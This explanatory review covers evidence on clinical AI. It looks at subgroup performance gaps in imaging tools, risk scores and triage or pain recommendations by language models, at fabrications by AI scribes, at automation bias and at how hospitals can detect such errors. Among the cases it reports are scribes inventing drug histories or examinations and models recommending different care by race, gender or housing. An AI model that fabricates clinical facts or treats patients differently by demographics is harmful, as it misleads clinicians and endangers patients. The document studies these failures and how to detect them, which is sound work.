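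Age made a clearer difference in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025). All three AI systems performed significantly better in women over 70 than in women in their forties. Setting the threshold score for recommending a recall using only women in their forties, then applying it to women of all ages, raised the false positive rate by 130% to 232%, depending on the system, and cancer detection by 19% to 36%. A hospital's choice of threshold could therefore create an age-related problem, even if it bought the same software as everyone else.

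### Lung clots and brain bleeds

In *Beyond FDA Clearance*, Dapamede, Khosravi and colleagues evaluated two commercial tools in use at Emory University in Atlanta on scans from April to October 2023. One detects blood clots in the lungs (8,966 scans) and the other detects bleeding in the brain (14,637 scans). They report equitable performance by race, ethnicity, age and sex.

Both tools did worst in outpatients. Sensitivity for clots was 77.5% in outpatients (interval 58.8% to 85.0%) and 80.3% overall. For bleeds it was 87.4% (76.8% to 95.5%) and 92.2% overall. The outpatient intervals include the overall figures, so these differences could be due to chance. In the manufacturer's own tests for FDA clearance, the clot tool's sensitivity was 93.0%, almost 13 points higher than at Emory, but its specificity was lower (93.7% against 98.0%).

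The reference labels came from radiologists' reports, which a language model sorted into positive and negative. If both the radiologist and the software missed a small bleed, the software's answer counted as correct, which could hide a gap just as oximeter errors can.

### Risk scores

Evidence by group is much harder to find for scores that predict deterioration, sepsis or readmission. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pools results from 542,983 hospital encounters for the Epic Deterioration Index, a widely used score. The pooled AUROC was 0.79 (interval 0.77 to 0.80), meaning the score has about a 79% chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above one who doesn't. This is an average over all patients, so it can't show whether the score works less well for some groups.

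A hospital's settings, such as the alarm threshold, would also affect any gap. In one evaluation of the same index, alarms set at a threshold of 41 flagged 50% of patients who deteriorated, and alarms set at 54 flagged 24%. The size of subgroup gaps in these scores is an open question that needs a proper search of local evaluations. The cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined remains the best-documented case of a gap in a deployed risk score.

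A risk score can have the same AUROC in two groups but still underpredict risk in one and overpredict it in the other. SOFA-2, which is not an AI tool, rates how badly a patient's organs are failing, using measurements that many AI risk scores also use. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.77 for both men and women in intensive care. But women were generally more likely to die than men with the same score, so the score slightly underpredicted women's risk and slightly overpredicted men's.

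Calibration was worst among patients with no recorded race or ethnicity, who made up 14.3% of the total. Of these patients, 14.1% died in intensive care, compared with 7.2% overall, and their odds of dying were about 1.9 times what the score predicted. Perhaps staff had less time to complete the sickest patients' records. An audit that excludes everyone with missing data would leave out the group with the largest gap.

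### Ambient scribes

Published results for scribes contain few usable numbers by patient group. Rabotin and colleagues tested two scribes in a Spanish-English simulation with interpreters. When the interpreter misreported the patient's words to the clinician, the mistake reached the note in eight of ten cases with one scribe and all ten with the other. When the interpreter misreported the clinician's words to the patient, the mistake reached the note in three of ten cases with the first scribe and two of ten with the second. The scribes may have relied more on the English they heard, which came directly from the clinician but only through the interpreter for the patient. These results suggest that the patient's account is more at risk, but ten scripted mistakes of each kind can't give a reliable rate.

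*The MediVoice implementation journey* (2026) reports that staff who piloted a scribe in Singapore found it worked well in English, Mandarin and Malay but less well in Hokkien and Cantonese. It gives no error rates. In *Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters* (2026), eight clinicians scored notes that three commercial scribes produced from ten scripted consultations. The scripts included a companion who joins in, an evasive patient and a regional dialect, Gronings. Ten scripts can show that a scribe handles a dialect poorly, but not how often speakers of that dialect would get a worse note.

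The best figures for speech impairment come from tests of speech recognisers, such as Mei and colleagues' test on people with aphasia. These tests measure the transcript, not the finished note.

Physicians' ratings don't fill this gap in the evidence. At UC Davis, physicians reported possible bias in four of the 356 notes they rated (1.1%). In their survey, Taylor and colleagues asked whether the note included or left out anything that might increase the risk of unfair treatment for vulnerable groups. A physician can answer that when a note calls a patient "difficult" for no good reason, but can't tell from one note whether the scribe makes more mistakes for some patients than for others.

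Suppose a scribe fabricates something in 10% of notes from ordinary visits and 20% of notes from visits with an interpreter. A physician rates 11 notes, the median at UC Davis, and two of them come from interpreted visits. There is a 64% chance that neither of those two contains a fabrication. If one does, it looks like any other fabrication, so the physician has no reason to report it as bias. The doubled rate becomes visible only when someone combines many physicians' ratings and compares them by group. Taylor and colleagues linked the ratings to patients' characteristics, but only to describe the sample. With 41 fabrications in total, a comparison would have been very imprecise anyway.

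### The same emergency case with a different patient

Researchers can test a language model for bias by changing only the patient's background in a written case. A Mount Sinai team published a test of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage, tests, treatment and mental health. They compared these with physicians' judgements and with each model's answers when the case had no demographic details.

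The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as the researchers considered clinically indicated. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often directed Black and homeless patients towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases.

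An earlier and smaller version of the study, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gives effect sizes for individual models. It used 500 invented cases and 23 backgrounds. These are some of the significant differences from the version with no demographic details:

| Recommendation | Model | Patient | Change |
|---|---|---|---:|
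| Mental health assessment | GPT-4o | Homeless | +73.3% |
| Mental health assessment | GPT-4o | Transgender man | +40.6% |
| More intensive treatment setting | Phi-3.5-mini | Homeless | +13.6% |
| More advanced tests | Qwen-2-72B | High income | +7.4% |
| Urgent triage | Llama-3.1-70B | Black | +2.7% |

The effects on mental health recommendations were much larger than those on triage, where only two of the nine models showed significant differences. For Black patients, the difference in triage was towards more urgent care. Some of the increase in mental health recommendations for homeless patients could be reasonable, since a doctor might also want to ask about their mental health. But the comparison with physicians in the published version suggests that the increase was much larger than this would justify.

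### Newer models

Two 2026 audits tested newer models on narrower tasks, with rather different results. The first, *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), used real records from a Boston emergency department to make 9,346 pairs of cases, changing the patient's gender within each pair and giving each version a matching first name. Five models then scored how urgently each patient needed care. The two scores differed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, with the other three models in between.

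These percentages overstate the bias because the changes went in both directions. Gemini-3-Flash changed its score in 11.7% of pairs, and the woman got the less urgent score 1.34 times as often as the man (interval 1.19 to 1.52). The woman therefore got the less urgent score in about 6.7% of pairs and the man in about 5.0%, a net difference of 1.7 points. Nemotron changed its score nearly four times as often, but the same calculation gives a net difference of about 1.8 points, this time against men. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the most uneven ratio, giving the woman the less urgent score 2.15 times as often as the man (1.90 to 2.44).

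Gemini changed its answer in only 0.4% of repeats of an identical prompt, so changing the gender and name clearly did affect its scores. A patient's wait could still depend on a first name, even though the effects nearly cancel out. Removing the name, age and gender cut Gemini's rate of changed scores to 0.5%, with little loss of agreement with the original triage decisions.

The other audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), tested 17 models in 24 configurations. It varied the patient's race and sex across six new cases and 50 that clinicians had written for an earlier study, stating these directly in some versions and only implying them through a name in others. In the wider test of all 17 models, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Every difference in pain ratings was within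 one point on a ten-point scale.

The result for opioids was less certain. In a smaller test of four models, the researchers couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. The choice of model and settings mattered much more than race or sex. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

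The two audits don't necessarily contradict each other. Triage and pain treatment are different tasks, and 9,346 pairs can reveal a much smaller bias than 56 cases can. Neither audit fully repeats the Mount Sinai study, which also varied income, housing and sexual orientation and found some of its largest effects for those details. Young and Matthews describe another triage audit that found harmful changes when a case mentioned homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use, but not when the patient's race, language or insurance changed. The models named in the two audits are mostly small or from 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

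When models answer in free text, the result can also depend on which judge classifies the answers. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models judge the same medical advice. Their average agreement score was 0.118, not far above chance. On one question about patients' writing styles, two of the judges gave statistically significant results in opposite directions. The researchers found no significant differences in treatment advice by race or gender, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because the judges were so inconsistent.

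### From written cases to real patients

A test on written cases is good evidence that the changed detail caused the different answer, but it is a poor estimate of the gap in a hospital. There are several reasons for this, some of which could make the estimate too high and others too low.

The test can overstate the gap. Most of these studies made the model choose from a short list or fill in a fixed form, but a real tool may only draft a note or suggest a reply. The tool may never receive the patient's income or sexual orientation, and a clinician can reject its output. The test can also understate the gap, because it only swaps a label, such as "White" for "Black", in a neat paragraph, while real records differ in other ways too. One patient's file may contain stigmatising phrases from earlier visits, and another's may be nearly empty because the patient rarely sees a doctor.

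The opioid results also show why a hospital can't rely on another hospital's test, since a product's behaviour depends on its model, instructions and settings. A written test on the exact configuration in use is a cheap way to find problems before patients are involved. Someone still has to compare the tool's live outputs by group to learn how often those problems affect care. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* says that its researchers planned to pilot models in hospitals next.

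### From a gap to harm

A gap in a tool's performance harms patients only if it changes what happens to them. Suppose a brain-bleed tool misses more bleeds in older patients. In a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan within minutes, the gap may have no effect. But in a hospital where the tool's results set the order in which scans are read, older patients with bleeds will wait longer, and on a busy night some could get worse before anyone looks at their scans.

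The breast-screening simulation by Oberije and colleagues comes closer to measuring harm than most of this evidence, because a missed cancer can delay treatment. But the researchers used old scans and didn't follow patients whose care the AI had changed. The language model tests are further from measuring harm. An unnecessary mental health assessment could distress a patient or delay the right diagnosis, or it could take ten minutes and do no harm.

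In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They found trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. Three of these had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Nine of the 34 trials reported a subgroup analysis, three of them by race or ethnicity and none by language. Some trials excluded people who didn't speak English, so they couldn't show whether the device worked less well for those people.

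## Why do these harms go unnoticed?

Hardly any trials of clinical AI measure patient outcomes, so hospitals mostly learn about harm when somebody notices it. Harm is easiest to notice when someone sees the failure happen at a particular time and place. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation of AI-assisted devices republished by Tuoi Tre News, describes such cases involving TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head.

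One patient alleges in a lawsuit that TruDi misdirected the surgeon during a sinus operation in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022, and that this injured a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and led to a stroke. Another patient's lawsuit describes an operation in May 2023 in which blood from a carotid artery sprayed onto a company representative who was watching.

The AI's role is still in dispute. Acclarent, the company that sold TruDi, denies the allegations in both lawsuits, which were pending when Reuters published. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury, and Reuters couldn't verify the patients' claims. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the company added AI, and at least 100 in the four years after. Nobody has published the number of operations in each period, so the rates can't be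 compared. An FDA recall notice (2025) describes an accuracy problem with certain combinations of adapter and patient tracker, but it doesn't mention AI.

In both lawsuits, though, it was clear that something had gone wrong. A stroke is hard to overlook, and lawyers can question the people who were in the room. A fabricated sentence or a subgroup performance gap rarely produces an event that is so easy to notice and investigate.

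### A false sentence among true ones

Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let a urologist use an AI scribe to transcribe her first appointment. After kidney stone surgery in March 2026, she read the urologist's letter to her family doctor. It said that she took small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which might explain earlier bleeding around her kidneys. *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated* (Cockburn, 2026) reports that she has never taken them.

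The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but couldn't determine how the claim got there. The claim seemed to come from an error in "dictation or transcription". The scribe could have mistranscribed something or fabricated the claim.

The false claim seemed to explain a problem Green really had, so a family doctor reading the letter would have had little reason to question it. Green found it only because she read a letter addressed to someone else. Elizabeth Deveny, who runs the Consumers Health Forum of Australia, told Cockburn that patients often find such mistakes by chance.

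A language model's errors are hard to notice because they read as smoothly as the rest of the note, whereas a gap or an illegible word in handwritten notes shows the reader that something is missing. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) makes this point with a case from the audit by Fox and colleagues, in which a clinician decided against a thumb splint and the note did not record the change of mind.

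Some errors in AI scribes' notes stand out, but others can be detected only by someone who was in the room. *AI scribes in practice*, from the Australian medical indemnity organisation Avant, quotes doctors whose scribes recorded a contraceptive pill for a male patient, which any reader would question, and "Father happy with progress" as family history. Another doctor described one or two neurological findings, and the scribe wrote up an entire neurological examination, most of which never happened.

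Doctors notice absurd errors more easily than plausible ones, so lists of the errors they have noticed will contain too many absurd ones. Plausible errors can also be more dangerous. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, found mistakes in both drug names and diagnoses. A wrong drug name is hard to spot when it is the name of another real drug.

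### Checking a draft from memory

The doctor who signs a note is often the only person who could spot an examination the AI invented, and may have seen a dozen other patients since the visit. Checking every sentence against the recording would take longer than writing the note. So most doctors read the draft and judge whether it sounds right, and a fluent fabrication usually does.

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested how doctors edit under time pressure. They took 100 general medicine admissions to NYU Langone, a New York health system, from December 2023. Each admission had two hospital-course summaries, the clinicians' original and a draft by a tool using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) had ten minutes to read each patient's record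 and three minutes to improve each summary, without being told who or what had written it.

The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the physicians' summaries. Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs, with two physicians judging each pair. In 52 of the 200 comparisons (26%), they judged that the edited physician's summary had fewer fabrications. They judged that the edited AI draft had fewer in 9.5% and saw no difference in the rest.

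This fits automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without adequate checking. William Small, the lead author, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* that AI can convince clinicians its text is correct. But the residents may also have edited the AI drafts less because those drafts needed less work. The senior physicians rated the edited AI versions more complete, and in 43 of the 52 comparisons they judged the physician's version only slightly freer of fabrications.

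The senior physicians saw only the edited summaries and compared them without counting errors, so the result can't show how many fabrications the residents removed or missed. The residents may also have missed more errors under the three-minute limit than they would on a normal working day.

A 2025 simulation measured missed errors directly. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to invented patients, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four drafts contained serious errors: one misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

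At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the tool and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use.

Most of these errors were bad or outdated advice rather than fabrications, and some doctors might have missed the blood clot when writing their own reply. Still, a doctor needs only general medical knowledge to see that a child's symptoms suggest ketoacidosis, but must also remember the particular patient to detect an invented detail about them.

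Automation bias also affects people who aren't in a hurry. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians an image-based explanation of the AI's answer didn't significantly reduce this loss.

Clinicians could check AI output less carefully as the tools improve. Deveny told Cockburn that people check the output carefully for the first few weeks, then stop because they assume it is right. Sean Stevens, a family doctor in Perth who advises a scribe company, said he corrected several things in every transcription three years ago and now makes one correction in every third or fourth.

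When a doctor corrects fewer of an AI scribe's notes, the scribe has probably improved, but the number of corrections also depends on how carefully the doctor reads. Suppose the scribe's error rate falls from 10% of notes to 1%, while the share of errors that the doctor misses rises from 20% to 80%. The doctor now corrects 0.2% of notes instead of 8%, a fortyfold drop, but the share of signed notes with an error has only fallen from 2% to 0.8%.

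### A gap that no single case reveals

A doctor who checks every output perfectly could still miss a subgroup gap, because the gap is a difference between rates and can't be seen in any single output. Suppose an imaging tool detects 90% of cases of a disease in every group of patients. Then the hospital buys a new scanner, and the tool's sensitivity falls to 70% in a group that makes up 10% of cases. If sensitivity stays at 90% for all other patients, the overall figure falls only to 88%.

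| | Cases | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Affected group | 100 | 90 (90%) | 70 (70%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 810 (90%) | 810 (90%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 880 (88%) |

Missed cases in the affected group have tripled, from 10 to 30, but overall sensitivity has fallen only from 90% to 88%. With 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 88% runs from about 86% to 90%, so the hospital could easily attribute the drop to chance.

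Overall sensitivity can even rise. If a software update had come with the scanner and raised sensitivity for everyone else to 93%, the tool would now detect 907 of the 1,000 cases, and the hospital would see an improvement from 90% to 90.7%.

Individual doctors are also unlikely to notice these harms because each sees too few patients from the affected group to tell a higher error rate from chance, as was true of the physicians who rated scribe notes at UC Davis.

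### Late effects and lost evidence

The surgical patients had strokes around the time of their operations, but a false statement in a record can sit there for years before anyone relies on it. Green was receiving workers' compensation and worried that a mention of illegal drugs could affect her case. *Is AI A-OK*, a medicolegal article for Australian family doctors, explains that when a doctor and patient disagree about a consultation, courts often prefer the doctor's account if the record supports it. An uncorrected fabrication could therefore count as evidence against the patient.

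Harm usually has several possible causes. If a patient with a low risk score deteriorates overnight, the illness, a busy ward and a delayed blood test could all have contributed. Sometimes there is no event to investigate. Patients whom the cost algorithm ranked too low missed out on extra care, but they had no reason to know that a programme existed or that software had helped choose who got in.

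The evidence may also be gone. An investigator with the recording and transcript of Green's appointment could check whether anyone had mentioned mushrooms and whether the error began in the transcript or the letter. Clinics have good privacy reasons to delete recordings soon after the doctor signs the note, but doing so may make it impossible to trace an error that a patient finds months later.

Running the software again may not reproduce the error, because the output can change from one run to the next, as it did at Mount Sinai. Vendors also change their products. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates.

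### What incident systems record

Hospitals ask staff to report incidents, but someone must first recognise that something went wrong, connect it with the AI tool and take the time to file a report. Many incidents go unreported, even when the harm is physical.

The inspector general of the US health department checked whether hospitals had captured 299 harm events that reviewers had found among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals surveyed about 266 of these events had not captured 49% of them in any incident or surveillance system (Advisory Board, *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events*, 2025). Staff often didn't consider the event to be harm, or it wasn't standard practice to record it (HHS OIG, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*).

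Hospitals reported even fewer events to outside authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* counts 94 captured events, 15 of which hospitals had to report to Medicare's administrators or their state. They reported five of those 15. These figures cover all patient harm, not just harm involving AI. A fabricated sentence is probably less likely to be reported, since it may not have hurt anyone yet.

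The FDA's national database of device reports may also be an unreliable way to compare AI devices. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean those products are worse, since their manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting.

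None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional. The database classed two events as deaths, but the reports either described the death as unrelated to the device or gave no sign that the device was involved.

Each report also has to fit one of three categories: malfunction, injury or death. A stuck sensor counts as a malfunction, but a model that works as designed and misses more disease in one group doesn't fit any of the three. A single report also couldn't show that pattern.

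Other counts cover different devices and years. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events, all involving 36 of its 691 devices. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Relevant reports are also hard to find because regulators' device naming systems have no codes for AI, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. Software that regulators don't class as a medical device, including many AI scribes, may not appear in regulators' databases at all.

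A report can also exaggerate a problem. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the example shows why an unverified count of reports, which may be too high or too low, is a poor measure of harm.

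### Could few reports mean little harm?

Perhaps there are few reports because clinicians catch the important errors and the rest don't matter much. In the children's emergency trial, for example, clinicians removed most of the unsupported additions before signing. Many doctors at Avant's event also said they routinely check and correct their AI notes.

In Stanford (2026), physicians who gave feedback on 100 hospital-course summaries found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and fabrications in 2%. They rated 88 unedited drafts as having no potential for harm, 21 as having mild potential and one as having moderate potential (the total exceeds 100, presumably because some drafts had more than one rating). The draft rated moderate left out that a patient had already finished a course of antibiotics, and independent reviewers later decided it posed no risk.

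*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared summaries written by physicians and by AI for 100 hospital stays. The AI summaries had a higher average harm score, 0.84 against 0.36, but both averages were low on a scale that goes up to 7. Only one AI summary scored 4 or more.

Clinicians also seem more selective about drafted replies in practice than in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York had an overall usage rate of 19.4%. But the tool drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response, so an unused draft wasn't necessarily read and rejected.

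Together these results suggest that most errors in drafts do little damage, but they are weaker evidence that serious harm is rare. Physicians rate only the errors they notice, so missed errors would also lower the harm scores. The samples are also small. Even if none of 100 sampled drafts could cause severe harm, the true rate could still be about 3%.

A better test would measure patients' health without relying on anyone to spot an AI error. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe two studies in Kenyan clinics that come close, though the tool gave clinicians recommendations instead of writing notes. In the first, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these reached the final documentation. The second, a randomised trial with 9,691 patients, found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that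 investigators attributed to the tool.

This is the best evidence for the reassuring view, since patients did no worse on average even though harmful advice was fairly common. But the average may combine benefits and harms. In the first study, reviewers found 118 encounters in which an existing risk had disappeared, about as many as contained harmful advice. Fourteen days is also too short for a missed cancer or a false drug history to have much effect.

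### Telling low harm from low detection

A low number of incident reports can mean that errors harmed few patients or that staff reported few of the harms. Suppose two hospitals each sign 100,000 AI-drafted notes a year, and each receives two reports of harm. Errors might have harmed four patients at one hospital, where staff reported half the cases, and 200 at the other, where staff reported 1%. The lack of known incident reports about AI scribes in Ontario could also reflect either little harm or little reporting.

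Each hospital needs to know how many notes it produced with an AI scribe, because complaints will rise as more doctors use the tool. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) cites surveys of Australian family doctors in which regular scribe use rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025. Complaints could nearly double over that period without any product getting worse. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about self-driving cars, where a company that drives more miles has more chances to crash.

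The hospital also needs an estimate of errors that doesn't depend on the people who missed them. It could keep the recordings for a random sample of 1,000 signed notes and have independent reviewers compare each note with its recording. The reviewers could then check whether each serious error had been reported in the incident system, much as the US inspector general did with harm events. If they found 20 serious errors and only one was in the system, staff were reporting about 5% of serious errors.

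If they found none, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%, which still allows for up to 300 affected notes among 100,000. The hospital would have to follow the patients to learn how many of those errors hurt someone. Hardly anyone collects either kind of data for scribes. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 52 scribe studies in which accuracy audits were rare and harm monitoring was almost absent.

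To detect a performance gap between subgroups, a hospital needs outcomes for enough patients in each group, including patients the tool didn't flag, because staff may not check on them until they get worse.

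## How can fabricated statements be detected in routine use?

The surest way to find fabrications that clinicians missed is to compare signed notes with their recordings, but a reviewer can check only a few notes an hour. Software can check every note for a few cents each, though it raises false alarms and misses some fabrications. A hospital needs both methods to cover every note and know its true error rate.

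### Reading a sample of notes

For a routine review, the hospital draws notes at random from everything the scribe produced that month, because notes that staff send in will mostly contain errors somebody has already noticed. A clinician who did not see the patient compares each note with the recording and, following a written standard, marks every unsupported statement. Reviewers need the recording because the transcript can itself be wrong, as with the seven-day antibiotic course from the invented phone call.

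If a share *p* of notes contain an error, the chance that *n* random notes contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p* (the "rule of three"). To rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, reviewers have to read about 3,000 notes and find no errors. If they read 300 and find none, they can only rule out a rate above 1 in 100.

This assumes that reviewers never miss an error. If they catch half of the errors, 3,000 clean reviews only rule out a rate above 1 in 500. A sample that large makes sense for rare, serious errors, such as an invented allergy in a signed note. Measuring common errors takes far fewer notes. For example, 30 fabrications in 300 drafts would put the rate at 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%.

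Reviewers can find more errors in the same time by concentrating on risky notes, such as those from telephone visits or visits with a new prescription. The results then need reweighting. Suppose 1,000 of a month's 10,000 notes are high-risk. Reviewers read 200 of these and find errors in 40 (20%), then read 100 of the other 9,000 and find errors in five (5%). They found errors in 15% of the notes they read, but the estimate for the whole month is much lower:

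0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%

A rating form is quicker than marking every statement, but gives less detail. The UC Davis survey relied on the treating physician's memory, while the PDSQI-9 is for reviewers who can check the source notes. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents the PDSQI-9, which was designed for AI summaries of patient records. It scores nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and whether the summary cites its sources. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations, which typically took about 10 minutes each, so evaluating 3,000 summaries would take about 500 hours.

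Averaged across several raters, the scores were consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.867, where 1 is perfect. If the average covered five raters, the figure for a single rater would be about 0.57. Croxford and colleagues had also instructed two of their three models to make mistakes, and raters agree more easily when summaries differ that much. An accuracy score also doesn't identify which sentence is false.

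Percent agreement overstates how well reviewers agree about rare errors. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, four physicians all agreed in 85% of cases, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.16. The paper calls the low kappa an artefact of how rare errors were.

Two reviewers can agree on most statements and still disagree about which ones are fabricated. If each flags five of 100 statements, and only one statement is on both lists, they agree on 92 of the 100 but on just one of the nine that either flagged. Reviewers who each flagged five at random would agree on 90.5 on average, so kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is 0.16. A hospital should therefore report agreement on flagged statements separately.

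### Checking each statement against the source

Automated checkers split a text into single claims, look for evidence about each one in the source, and label the claim as supported or not. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for hospital records. A language model rewrites a summary and every earlier note in the patient's file as simple statements, and those from the notes form a searchable database of facts. For each statement in the summary, the software retrieves the most relevant facts, and a language model labels the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed" and gives a reason.

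One summary stated that a man needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes showed that staff had put the tube in for a procedure, so the statement was labeled "not supported". An error like this is hard to spot by eye because the man did have both septic shock and a breathing tube.

The researchers tested the system on the records of 100 patients from a Boston hospital. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference. When all three disagreed, more clinicians reviewed the statement. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released the final version of the dataset, which has 13,070 statements, as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*. The first round of labelling took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours in total, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, one person would need more than two hours to check a 60-statement summary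 like those at Mount Sinai.

According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), VeriFact agreed with clinicians' judgements 93.2% of the time in the published results, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. These figures measure different things, so they do not establish HLTH's claim that the software outperforms clinicians. VeriFact was compared with a combined verdict, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, whereas the clinicians were compared with each other. Two clinicians who are each right 94% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would agree only about 89% of the time. VeriFact may therefore be about as accurate as one clinician, and using it would still save clinicians a great deal of time.

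Clinicians agreed much less about possible errors. In AI-written summaries, their agreement was 34.0% on statements that at least one of them had labelled "not supported". When only two of three reviewers agree, one of the three possible pairs agrees, or 33%, so the result suggests that all three clinicians rarely called the same statement unsupported. This limits what the test can show about VeriFact, because the reference labels are least certain for the statements that matter most.

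VeriFact treats the patient's record as true, so it would accept the phone note's "abdomen soft" once that note was in the record. HLTH reports that VeriFact can't detect omissions and did worse on notes written by people. VeriFact can also mislabel a true statement if its search misses the relevant note.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* points out that the system doesn't identify which facts matter most for a patient's care. It also cites a finding that some language models extract up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. The number of facts extracted affects the error rate, since two fabrications are 4% of 50 statements but 1.5% of 130.

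A scribe's transcript is often short enough for the checker to read in full without a search, but the results still depend on how the labels are defined. A prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) instructs a model to compare claims with a clinician's summary and disregard medical plausibility. A plausible claim that the summary doesn't mention is "not addressed", and a claim that turns a possibility into a definite finding is "contradicted". If a checker applied these rules to the phone call, "likely urinary tract infection" would be "not addressed", because the doctor never named a diagnosis.

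A checker can also work without a language model. Zeba and colleagues break each statement into an entity, an attribute, a value and a time, then use fixed rules to compare numbers, dates and negations with the record. For instance, the rules would flag a note that gives the duration of nitrofurantoin as seven days when the record gives three. An auditor can trace every decision, but the rules cover rare and specialised topics less well, and an error in splitting a statement will carry through to the result.

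Other tools help the clinician check the text. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested a summary in which clicking on a sentence opens the original note at the best-matching passage. The software represents each sentence as a list of numbers and looks for the source sentence with the most similar list. A similarity of 0.70 or more counts as "verified". Forty-six clinicians gave the interface an average usability score of 86 out of 100. But the charts were invented, two of the three authors work for a vendor, and the study didn't measure whether clinicians caught more errors.

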